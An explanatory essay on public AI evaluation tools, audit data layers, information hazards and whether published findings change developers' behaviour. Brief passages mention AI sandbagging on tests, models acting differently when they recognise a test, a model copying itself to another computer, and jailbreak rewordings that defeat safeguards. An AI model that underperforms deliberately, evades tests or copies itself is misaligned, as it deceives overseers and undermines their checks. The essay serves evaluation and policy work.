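# Public AI evaluation tools: how they are meant to reduce harm, and what they should and should not publish

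## What public AI evaluation tools are and what data they produce

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model. It may measure what the model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its developer can stop it from doing certain things. Developers, the companies that build models, run many tests before a release and publish some of the results in a model report, or system card. Government institutes, nonprofits and specialist firms also test models. An audit is an outside party's examination of a developer's models, safeguards or practices, and it often draws on information the public cannot see. Public AI evaluation tools make some of this work available to everyone. They include software for running tests, standard sets of test questions, published audit reports, and web pages that gather results for many models.

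Lawmakers have started to rely on outside testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and Illinois's SB 315, which requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to hire an independent auditor every year. A hospital choosing a model, or a journalist writing about one, cannot require such audits and depends on what others publish.

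### Four kinds of tool

Test software lets people run evaluations on a model of their choice. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released Inspect, an open-source package, in May 2024. Its documentation divides an evaluation into three parts. A dataset pairs each prompt with a correct answer or guidance for grading. A solver then puts the prompt to the model. The simplest solvers only collect the reply, while elaborate ones give the model software tools and let it work through many steps. A scorer grades the output by matching text or using another model to judge it. Inspect saves a log of the run, which the user can read question by question.

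Inspect is widely used outside UK AISI, which built it. UK AISI counted more than 240 contributors in its June 2026 post, *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. Users include Apollo Research, an evaluator that gave up its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator that built its testing platform on it. The package record for UK AISI's *inspect-ai* (2026) lists a 26 September 2026 release under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to copy and change the code.

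Petri is software for testing how a model tends to behave. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, launched it in October 2025. An "auditor" model acts out simulated scenarios with the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcripts for behaviours such as deception, flattery and cooperation with harmful requests. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in May that the nonprofit had taken over development. Anthropic said the results would look more neutral if the tool were independent of any AI developer. A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, so the current major version, Petri 3.0, has an add-on that runs tests inside the instructions and surrounding software of a real product.

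A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with fixed scoring rules, so it can be used to compare models. For example, LAB-Bench is a set of multiple-choice questions about biology research. Many benchmarks now come ready to run. Generality Labs' *Inspect Evals* (2026), a library maintained by a London nonprofit, holds more than 200 evaluations written for Inspect. Its latest release was on 23 November.

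Audit reports describe what an outside party found when it examined a developer. METR has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. One of its reports is about red-teaming the systems Anthropic uses to monitor AI agents inside the company. Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws.

A dashboard is a regularly updated public page that shows results for several models or developers in a fixed format. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards*, a recent example, collects published evaluations in one place and marks what each publisher left out, such as the prompts or the evaluator's identity. Readers can see, for example, when a publisher reports a score of 80% without explaining how it was obtained.

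### Capability tests, safeguard tests and studies of people

Two evaluations of the same model on the same subject can produce very different results because they measure different things. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, distinguishes three objectives for evaluations.

A capability test looks for the upper limit of what a model can do, usually before the developer has added safeguards (measures to stop people from using its dangerous abilities). Evaluators call the work of reaching that limit elicitation. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the usual methods: better prompts, extra training on the subject, software that gives the model tools or repeated attempts, and ways around any safeguards already in place. A safeguard test measures how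 much harmful output the model still produces with its safeguards on, including in response to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat them. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people by comparing the results of a group that uses it with those of a group that doesn't.

In safety work, uplift means how much a model or a piece of information increases a person's ability to cause harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that some researchers use the word more broadly, for any improvement in human performance, so a headline about "uplift" may not refer to harm.

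A hypothetical biology test, with made-up numbers, shows how the three results can differ. An evaluator writes 200 questions, each describing an ordinary laboratory procedure that has gone wrong, and asks for the cause. With its safeguards off, the model answers 124 correctly, or 62%. With them on, it refuses 190 of the 200. The evaluator then asks 100 students to fix such procedures in a laboratory. Half can use the internet and the model with its safeguards off, and the other half can use only the internet. Twenty students in the model group succeed, compared with 15 in the other, an uplift of ten percentage points that the evaluator could not have calculated from the 62% score.

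Real results show the same gap. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties (METR, 2026). That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that modelled the steps of producing a virus (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). Among novices who could use the leading models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The model group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. An analysis of all the tasks together, added after the main results, estimated that access to the models improved performance by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

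The trial leaves open whether models help. So few people finished that it could not rule out a sizeable effect, and it tested models from mid-2025, which are old for this field. It is also evidently easier for models to help people answer questions about laboratory work than to help them do it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, also from 2026, novices worked on eight biology benchmarks at a computer, and those with a model were roughly four times as accurate as those without.

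Even a good uplift study doesn't measure actual harm. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that safety evaluations measure proxies, since nobody carries out an attack to see whether it works. Time also limits uplift studies. UK AISI's early account said automated tests take a few days, while the most intensive tier, which can include studies of people, takes several weeks. Public tools will probably continue to hold far more capability scores than uplift results, and their readers will be tempted to treat the scores as measures of uplift.

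### The layers of audit data

Audit data is everything an evaluation produces, which is much more than a score. The table sorts this data into layers, from least to most detailed, using the invented biology test as an example.

| Layer | What it contains | In the invented test |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk judgment | The evaluator's conclusion about danger | "Some help to novices; safeguards adequate for release, with one reservation" |
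| Score | Results, with uncertainty and a human comparison | 62% correct (95% confidence interval 55–69%); biologists averaged 45% |
| Method | What the evaluator measured, on which version, and how | 200 written questions, safeguards off, a second model grading, people checking one answer in ten |
| Test items | The questions, correct answers and grading rules | The 200 faulty procedures and their solutions |
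| Transcripts | The full record of what the model received and produced | 200 exchanges, including wrong turns and searches |
| Elicitation details | The prompts, tools and extra training that raised performance | The set-up that lifted the score from 48% to 62% |
| Specific unfixed weaknesses | Working ways past the safeguards | One style of rewording that cuts refusals from 190 to 60 |

Developers already publish risk judgments, which are at the top of this table. In its model report for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic later reported a safeguard result in similarly broad terms, saying it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity for Claude Fable 5.1. Outsiders cannot check either judgment without material from further down the table.

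The score layer needs a margin of error. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide on the website of Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 87% may be no better. The method layer determines what the score measures. A score of 62% with safeguards off would mean something very different from the same score with them on.

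The layers sort evaluation material but do not rank it by risk, because more detail does not reliably mean more danger. Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* lists what a biology evaluation produces, from the research question to specific vulnerabilities, and warns that the sensitivity of many items depends on the result. A one-line finding that confirms a new biological threat could be more dangerous than a hundred pages of transcripts in which the model fails.

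Software also tends to mix these kinds of data. An Inspect log can hold the questions, prompts, model replies and grades in one file. Someone who publishes complete logs to be open may release most of the kinds of data in the table at once, perhaps unintentionally.

### How true information can do harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and so causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The information may be specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or a general idea that a capable person could develop alone. In audit data, hazardous test items and successful transcripts are the most likely to contain specific data of this kind.

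Publication creates an attention hazard when it draws an adversary's attention to a promising way to do harm. This can shorten the adversary's search through many options, even if every fact about the chosen one was already public. Suppose the invented report named the procedure with which the model helped students most. A malicious reader would learn where to start, even though the sentence contained no instructions. Secrecy carries a similar risk because, as Bostrom observed, a clumsy attempt to hide an idea suggests that the idea is valuable.

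Calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it. Bostrom deliberately left aside how common such harms are and how they compare with the benefits of information. Uplift, applied to the publication instead of the model, is the more useful measure here. It measures how much more a harmful person could do after reading the page. The page adds little if that person would have had the information anyway, which is known as counterfactual possession.

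### Who makes evaluations and who pays

Most of the evaluations that developers cite are their own. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 mapping, traced every evaluation in 75 public model reports to its evaluator and funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, leaving about 166 from outside, or just over two per report. The same outside organisations appear across developers, and some take money from the developers they help to evaluate. The funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources. The mapping could count only what evaluators and funders disclose, so it would miss hidden ties.

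*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names the main outside evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular among private bodies, and UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, among public ones. Funding is often indirect. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, funded benchmarks through an open call, and the British and American institutes then used benchmarks such as LAB-Bench to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Some support is in kind, such as the free model access that companies give METR. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, has committed to disclosing its sponsorship and data agreements with industry, and discloses that it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

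A public tool built from model reports covers only what developers chose to test and mention, though the results can still be accurate. Outside evaluators can rarely fill the gaps because most have had no access to developers' live internal systems.

### The decision about each layer

Developers already commonly withhold material needed to check their safety claims. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that, as a result, the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce. The Canadian guide also favours openness by default, but recommends withholding dangerous datasets, methods of attack, and test questions that could end up in a later model's training data. It distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer.

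Whoever builds, funds or judges a public evaluation tool therefore has to decide which layers to show, to whom, and when. In the invented test, few people would object to publishing the 62% score, or to telling the developer about the rewording before anyone else. Deciding whether to publish the 200 questions is harder, because outsiders need them to check the score, but developers could train on them and some might help a reader who wants to cause harm.

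## State how publication is supposed to reduce harm

A published test result reduces harm only if someone who reads it does something differently. A tool's theory of change is the chain of steps from publication to reduced harm. A mission statement usually gives only the first and last steps. METR's mission, for example, is to find and publish evidence about what AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well safeguards work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". Anyone building a tool also has to specify who will read the evidence, what they will decide, and why they would have decided otherwise without it.

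Supporters of public evaluation have proposed at least six ways that publishing results could reduce harm. Results could trigger a developer's own safeguards or expose the developer to public pressure. They could help governments write rules and help rival companies keep agreements. Outside scientists could use them to improve the tests, and people at risk from an attack could use them to prepare. Each route depends on different people acting, so a tool that suits one may be useless for another.

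### Triggering a developer's own safeguards

In 2023 METR and Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, developed the idea of a responsible scaling policy. Under such a policy, a developer writes down in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and which safeguards that model would need. Evaluators test for those abilities, and if the model has them, the developer puts the safeguards in place before going further. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), a podcast interview, METR's founder said METR would work out what to measure, which dangers a given result ruled out, and which safeguards the results called for. Many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea.

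Nobody could force a developer to follow a responsible scaling policy, so publication mattered. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky recalls that the plan relied on embarrassment, since a company that had publicly set itself a standard would work hard to meet it. Outsiders can only notice a failure if the company names the threshold before the test and then publishes the result. The company must also be able to build the safeguards the policy requires.

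There is some evidence that publication can affect decisions inside a company. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, because it could no longer make a good enough case that its model posed little risk of helping novices produce chemical or biological weapons. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks on these subjects without the policy, because the work needed help from many departments with other priorities. Anthropic also published a report explaining its safeguards. When staff later proposed changing one, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update. Karnofsky helped to design the policy, so he is not a neutral source, and he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

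The next thresholds seemed to require Anthropic to protect its models from theft by state-backed attackers, which Karnofsky thought it could not do in time without pausing development, perhaps for years. Declaring that a model had crossed one would have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls. The case for having someone else measure a result gets stronger the more that result would hurt the developer. The February 2026 version of the policy dropped the implied promise to pause development unilaterally and commits Anthropic to publishing reports on the level of risk and a roadmap of safety goals.

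A trigger also works only if the test detects the ability. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that success on a task proves a model can do at least that much, but failure is only weak evidence that it can't. On one cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several.

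Most evaluations are black-box tests, which look only at what goes into a model and what comes out. They could not distinguish a model that lacks a dangerous skill from one that recognises the test and deliberately does badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Extra training can sometimes bring out the hidden skill, but Barnett and Thiergart note that this requires examples to train on, and nobody has examples of an attack that humans have not yet invented. A score below the threshold is therefore a weak reason to leave safeguards off, though a score above it is still a good reason to add them.

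### Putting public pressure on developers

Some tools are meant to help customers, investors and journalists compare developers, so that a company that does worse than its rivals improves to avoid losing business or reputation. *Frontier AI Auditing* explains why the market does not already produce this result. A careless developer can make similar claims to a careful one while spending less on safety, and customers who cannot tell them apart have no reason to pay more for the careful one. Credible outside results would help the careful developer win contracts, particularly from governments and regulated industries.

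This works only if a worse result hurts the company, and a worse capability result may not. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay written when OpenAI's o1 model was new, that frightening findings suit developers because a model with dangerous skills also sounds like a powerful product. The press likes such findings too. So evaluators have a reason to look for dramatic abilities, and developers have a reason to feature them in model reports. Leicht remarks that a misbehavior rate of 1% makes almost as good a headline as 50%, so careful measurements of the rate have less of an audience.

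METR's best-known result, its time-horizon graph, shows that an evaluation can reach a different audience from the one its evaluator had in mind. The graph tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human. In *measuring is not enough anymore*, a researcher who wrote one of METR's test tasks looked at who had used the graph. Partners at Sequoia, a venture capital firm, cited it in January 2026 as the trend to bet on. The researcher concludes that the graph is more useful to investors and AI companies than to the public, and may attract money that speeds up AI development, but concedes that governments seem to learn from it too. The post's evidence is a handful of prominent articles, so it cannot show that anyone invested because of METR.

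The criticism applies to some scores more than others. A developer that trains its model to do better on a test of hacking skill has made the model more dangerous. A developer that raises the model's refusal rate in the invented biology test has probably improved its safeguards, unless it just trained the model on the 200 questions. The same post praises METR's tests of how well people can monitor AI systems, because developers should be aiming for a good score on them.

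Companies can also misuse good results. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than to protect people. For instance, a company might answer complaints about one kind of harm by pointing to a favorable report on another.

### Informing governments and standards

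Governments can require developers to make changes that public pressure can only encourage, but this takes action from more people. After an evaluator publishes a method and results, officials or a standards body must adopt a threshold or safety practice from them, a regulator must enforce it, and developers must comply. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations help because they give people who disagree about AI policy the same concrete evidence to argue over.

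Karnofsky hoped company policies would serve as a trial run for regulation, and to some extent they have. Much of the most promising regulation that has passed, or come close, calls for developers to have such a policy. As of February 2026, though, he saw nothing close to a law requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in certain circumstances. In his experience, officials care a great deal about what developers can do without slowing down much, so it is easier to require something companies already do. If he is right, evidence that one developer already runs a safeguard without slowing down much may be more useful to a regulator than an alarming capability score.

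Officials also have to agree on what a result means. Leicht calls this the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that can be seen as either animal. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model tried to copy itself to another computer after a tester told it to pursue its goal at any cost. People who already worried about this will notice the copying, while others will notice the instruction. Both have a point, and they will struggle to agree on a threshold beyond which the model should not be released. Leicht suggests that evaluators measure how often a model misbehaves without such prompting and explain what harm could realistically follow from a dangerous skill.

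Leicht also worries that audiences get used to alarming results. Developers had been releasing models alongside worrying findings that made no difference to the release. Leicht argues that evaluators should have objected loudly if those findings showed serious danger. But Leicht believed they only showed a trend that would matter later, and that reporting it dramatically would make people discount the next warning. A sceptic could then say that evaluators had worried about o1 too, and nothing happened. The remedy would be for evaluators, or another body that combines their results, to end with a recommendation, ranging from "don't release this" to "release it without limits", and to say whether each finding concerns this model or future ones.

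Recommendations would help, but honest ones will often be less definite than Leicht would like. More than nine months after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, and despite a large randomised trial, Karnofsky said the company still lacked both compelling evidence that the risk was high and a good case that it was low. He calls this the "grey zone" and expects developers to spend a long time in it. An evaluator in that position could still recommend a specific precaution and say what evidence would make it unnecessary.

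Governments also need to believe that evaluators are independent. Leicht noted that many prominent evaluators shared funders with policy groups that wanted governments to require evaluations, which gave opponents an easy line of attack. Two years later, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) made this kind of criticism of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, describing many of them as closely tied to industry and to charities in the effective altruism movement. For example, one member's chief executive had previously advised OpenAI on policy and worked for a philanthropic funder.

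Such ties don't show that any result is wrong, but they make results easier to dismiss. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), says evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest, keep full editorial control and refuse any payment that depends on their findings. METR goes further in one respect by turning down donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

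### Letting rivals cooperate

In explaining its mission, METR describes two ways people could unintentionally lose control of AI. Decision-makers might not see the danger coming, or some might see it and fail to coordinate. Publication could help with the second problem. Suppose two developers would each delay a release to finish a safeguard, but only if the other did the same. If publication lets each see the state of the other's safeguards, and each knows that the other can see too, that state becomes common knowledge. Each can then promise to delay if the other does, and check whether the other has kept its promise.

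A good test makes promises easier to rely on. In a hypothetical case, a developer could earn $100 million by secretly breaking an agreement that penalizes anyone who gets caught. The developer does better by keeping its word if the penalty, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, is more than $100 million. With a 10% chance, the penalty has to exceed $1 billion. A test that catches 80% of breaches lowers that threshold to $125 million, which the two sides are much more likely to agree on and enforce. The test achieves very little without commitments to keep running it when everybody seems to be complying and to impose the penalty when it catches a breach.

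Companies also need to know what their rivals are doing before they can agree on a standard. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, lists meeting this need as the first of three benefits of publishing evidence about loss of control. She says legal and social obstacles make it very hard for competitors to share details in private, so they mainly learn about each other's work from what they publish. Researchers at AI companies read rivals' system cards and risk reports for practical ideas about training and monitoring, but they rarely find enough detail to copy a method and test whether it works on their own models.

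Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, discusses a much more ambitious version of this idea. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposes that the United States and China regulate advanced AI jointly. Roughly, every AI researcher could see anything that any other researcher could see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. If one side disliked what the other was doing, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it. A public dashboard provides nothing like this, so a builder who hopes to support an international agreement should state which small part of the agreement the tool would check.

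Karnofsky disagrees, at least for now, that the race to build powerful AI is a coordination problem, because some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, better information won't produce an agreement, and it may even encourage those companies by showing how close they are. The disagreement is about what the companies want, so a builder could partly settle it by asking them whether they would sign a conditional promise and which measurement they would accept as proof that a rival had broken it.

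### Letting outside scientists check the tests

Publishing evaluation evidence and methods reduces harm indirectly. Other scientists look for mistakes or repeat the work, and the evaluators correct their tests. Everyone who relies on the results then has better evidence.

Cotra describes two other benefits of publication. First, it would help scientists outside AI companies take part in discussions about safety standards, which they struggle to do because they know so much less than scientists inside. They would bring different incentives, since a catastrophe would hurt them too but they have less to gain from moving fast. Second, publication lets people evaluate the evaluators. If an evaluator investigates a company and publishes only an overall verdict, outsiders can't tell whether the investigation was any good, and companies can get away with choosing a friendly evaluator. Cotra thinks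 outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Cotra cites METR's August 2026 report on an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as coming fairly close to this ideal. The report includes an appendix on methods, though METR did not share its prompts or code. Cotra also thinks the science does not yet support talk of "auditing" and "verifying", because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to verify. In Cotra's view, investigators should first produce much more evidence.

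Developers reply that they cannot publish everything. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. The company has therefore begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. *Frontier AI Auditing* also argues that public information is not enough, partly because readers need expertise to interpret it. Both sources still agree with Cotra that evaluators should publish reasons as well as verdicts, but the three are likely to disagree about how much evidence to include.

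Greater openness lets more people look for problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says thousands of individuals are willing to test models for risks, far more than developers employ or hire. These people are also more diverse and have no contracts with the developer, but they need access to the models and permission to test them. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour to protect people from legal consequences when they test models in the public interest.

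Better tests also help people decide which dangers to work on. Mayne's *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality* describes a theory of change in three stages. Researchers list the threats shown to be possible, measure how likely and how severe each one is, and send scarce money and talent to the worst. If a misleading test makes a model appear to scheme against its users when it is just following instructions, funders may put money that would have done more good elsewhere into work on scheming.

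Some researchers defend "scary demos" by arguing that they attract new funding. Mayne expects that they bring in more resources than they misdirect, but thinks this argument leaves out several problems. Exaggeration damages the field's credibility, the new money tends to stay committed to the threat that attracted it, and poor tests make it harder to tell whether anyone has made progress.

Even thorough checking will not reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists this among the limits of evaluation, along with the risk that people will trust the results too much. The paper calls evaluation necessary but not sufficient.

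### Warning defenders and the public early

METR says the world needs "evidence-backed early warnings" because events could move too quickly for people to respond once the danger is obvious. An evaluator finds a new AI ability and publishes the finding before many people can use that ability, so that those at risk can prepare. They might be security teams, health officials or workers whose jobs AI is about to automate.

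A warning has to come early enough for people to act on it. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator discovers in March that a new model can break into a common type of hospital software. It publishes a warning at the start of April, and by July anyone can download a cheap model that can do the same. Hospitals that can replace the software in two months will be safe, but those that need five months will still be vulnerable in July, and attackers may have learned from the warning where to look.

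Evaluators would need to test models earlier to give people more time. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so a tool that covers only public models starts testing late. Barnes told the interview programme 80,000 Hours that the gap between what AI companies have internally and what anyone has meaningfully overseen should not become arbitrarily large.

Early testing won't always help. Developers often look for precursors, weaker abilities they expect to appear before a dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart explain that the two might appear so close together that the next scheduled test comes too late. They might also appear at the same time, for instance if a new way of using a model improves both. A public tool should therefore avoid suggesting that a model is safe because tests found no precursors.

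### Calculate what the chain is worth

Each of these routes works only if several steps succeed in turn, so the chance of success falls quickly as steps are added. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for a tool intended to get developers to fix weak safeguards by reporting them.

| Step | Chance, if all the earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|
| The result is valid | 0.8 |
| Someone who can act sees it | 0.7 |
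| That person reads it correctly | 0.8 |
| That person acts on it | 0.3 |
| The action works | 0.6 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.081, so the whole chain succeeds about 8% of the time, even though no single step looks hopeless.

Suppose the builder can make only one improvement. Making the test perfectly valid raises 0.8 to 1, and the total to about 10%. Doubling the chance that someone acts, from 0.3 to 0.6, raises the total to about 16%. Evaluators are experts in measurement, so they will naturally favor the first improvement. The second may involve duller work, such as agreeing with a developer beforehand on who will receive results and how soon that person will reply. Action may well be the weak step in practice. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* found no specific and proportionate public response from the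 company for 154 of 179 significant findings.

Multiplying the numbers is correct only if each one is the chance that a step succeeds given that all the earlier steps did. If the builder estimates each step separately, the result is correct only when the steps are independent, and they usually aren't. A better test may also be more persuasive. If perfect validity raised the chance of action from 0.3 to 0.4, the total would be about 13% instead of 10%, which would strengthen the case for improving the test.

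It also assumes there is only one route to success, but the same finding might reach a regulator as well as the developer. If the second route had the same probabilities, and the two routes shared only the validity of the test, the chance that at least one would work would be about 15%. Publishing for two audiences can therefore be worthwhile, provided each can use what it gets.

Two further assumptions inflate the estimate. The first is that failures do no harm, but an invalid result could lead a developer to remove a safeguard it needed or spend months on a problem that did not exist. The second is that none of the fixes would have happened without the tool. If the developer would have found and fixed half of these weaknesses on its own, the tool is responsible for about 4%, not 8%.

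A low probability can still justify a tool, because a 4% chance of preventing a very serious accident might be worth far more than the cost of running some tests. These estimates are most useful for comparing designs and deciding which step to work on next. Their precise values are guesses until someone checks what readers did.

### Fill in a one-page template before building

After reviewing how people had used the time-horizon graph, *measuring is not enough anymore* recommends being more explicit about whom a measurement should inform and what they will do with it. The template below includes these, along with a date and a way to tell if the plan has failed. Both examples are invented. The first uses the biology test from the previous section, in which one style of rewording cut the model's refusals from 190 out of 200 to 60.

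| Field | What to write | Example: safeguard test | Example: dashboard for buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | One role that has the power to act | The developer's head of safeguards | A hospital group's purchasing manager |
| Decision | The choice this person faces, and what they would choose without the tool | Whether to release the model as it is; without the test, yes | Which of three models to license; without the dashboard, the cheapest |
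| Action | What a given result should lead them to do, with the threshold set in advance | If the model refuses fewer than 180 reworded questions, improve the safeguards and test again | Reject any model that reveals patient details in more than 1 of 100 attempts |
| Deadline | The last date on which the result could change the decision | 1 May, two weeks before release | 1 June, when the shortlist closes |
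| Sign of failure | Something observable that would show the chain has broken | On 15 May the developer releases a model that still refuses only 60 | The group licenses a model that failed, or the manager never opened the dashboard |

The decision row should include what the user would do without the tool, because a result that only confirms the existing plan won't reduce harm. The user's schedule sets the deadline, which may rule out the most thorough test. If a study of people would take until July and the purchasing manager must decide sooner, the manager needs a quicker measurement, with a note on what it leaves out.

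Page views and press coverage are poor signs of success, since a widely read result may change no decisions. A builder should fill in a separate page for each kind of reader they want to reach, because different readers will probably need different results at different times. Showing the page to the user before building anything also helps. If the purchasing manager says that the group always licenses the cheapest model, the builder can look for someone who sets the purchasing rules and fill in a new template for that person.

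## Check whether published findings change what anyone does

Developers rarely show publicly that they have acted on outside evaluators' findings. The best evidence comes from a study published on 18 November 2026 by the Belfer Center at Harvard. Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for responses to three and a half years of published evaluations.

### How the Belfer Center counted responses

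The researchers collected 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models from 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026. Some findings, such as a model's failure at a dangerous task, give the developer nothing to fix, so the researchers narrowed the list to 211 adverse findings. Each rested on empirical evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and could indicate a credible hazard under developers' own published safety frameworks. Using these frameworks makes it harder for developers to object that the evaluators worried about the wrong things. Of the 211 findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance.

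They then searched for each company's response. They counted a response if the company took a specific and proportionate step, such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. The company also had to document the step publicly and explicitly credit the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 significant findings (86%).

The Belfer Center researchers documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action. Counting individual findings probably understates how much evaluations influence policy, since legislators tend to act on a body of evidence and may not cite any one result. Still, a tool builder whose plan depends on a regulator ordering a developer to fix something has very little precedent for it.

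### Why 14% is a lower bound

Suppose an evaluator publishes the rewording weakness from the invented biology test, and the developer retrains the model until the rewording no longer works. The developer's release notes mention only "improved robustness". Publishing the finding led to a fix, but the Belfer count would show no response because the developer did not credit the finding.

Private fixes are probably common, because developers often hear about problems before the public does. In its pilot assessments, METR shared its full private findings with the developer's staff before publication, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* assumes that other evaluators would do the same. Under one of the paper's disclosure options, the public would learn only that an assessment took place, its purpose and its dates, so outsiders would have no findings to count.

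Confidentiality agreements can have a similar effect. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the terms OpenAI set for outside testers of GPT-5. They could publish freely about tests they ran independently on the released model, but needed the company's approval to publish work from before the release. Weaknesses that a developer hears about early, and can still fix cheaply, may therefore be the ones most often missing from the public record. The Belfer count also leaves out developers' own tests, which outnumbered outside ones in *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*

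Some companies may also have needed more time to respond. Those that received a finding in August 2026 had less than four months before the study came out.

*Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies manage AI risks, also relied on public documents, so it probably underestimated what companies do. Its researchers also warn against overestimating, because a company that acknowledges a risk has not necessarily done anything effective about it. Some of the 25 documented responses to evaluations may have failed, and in other cases a company may have credited an outside report for a fix it was already planning. So 14% is a minimum for how often companies respond, but not for how often publication makes them respond or how often the response reduces harm.

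The true figure could be much higher. If, hypothetically, developers had fixed a third of the other 154 problems without saying so, the response rate would be about 42%. Nobody outside the companies can currently tell whether the rate is 14% or 42%. That uncertainty matters little if the only goal is to get weaknesses fixed, but customers can't reward a fix they don't know about, and a rival deciding whether to keep its side of an agreement can't rely on one.

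### What 14% does to the chain calculation

In the previous section's hypothetical example, a tool had about an 8% chance of getting a weakness fixed, based partly on a 30% chance that someone who had seen and understood a valid result would act on it. If that 30% is changed to 14%, the overall chance falls to about 4% (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.14 × 0.6 = 0.038).

Even if there were no private fixes, this substitution may be too pessimistic because it may count the same losses twice. The 14% is a share of all significant findings, including any that nobody at the company read or that staff misunderstood, and the earlier steps in the chain already subtract those cases. At the other extreme, the 14% could replace the first four steps together, giving 0.14 × 0.6 = 0.084, or about 8%. This matches the original estimate only by coincidence, since the other numbers are invented.

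A builder therefore cannot tell from the Belfer figures which step is failing. A company that never saw a report needs a better channel for receiving it, one that disputes the result needs better evidence or a second test, and one that accepts the result but does nothing probably needs a stronger incentive. An evaluator can learn a lot about which problem it has by asking the company to confirm that it received the finding, say whether it agrees, and give a date for any fix. A dashboard can include a field for the answers.

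### Vague commitments are hard to break

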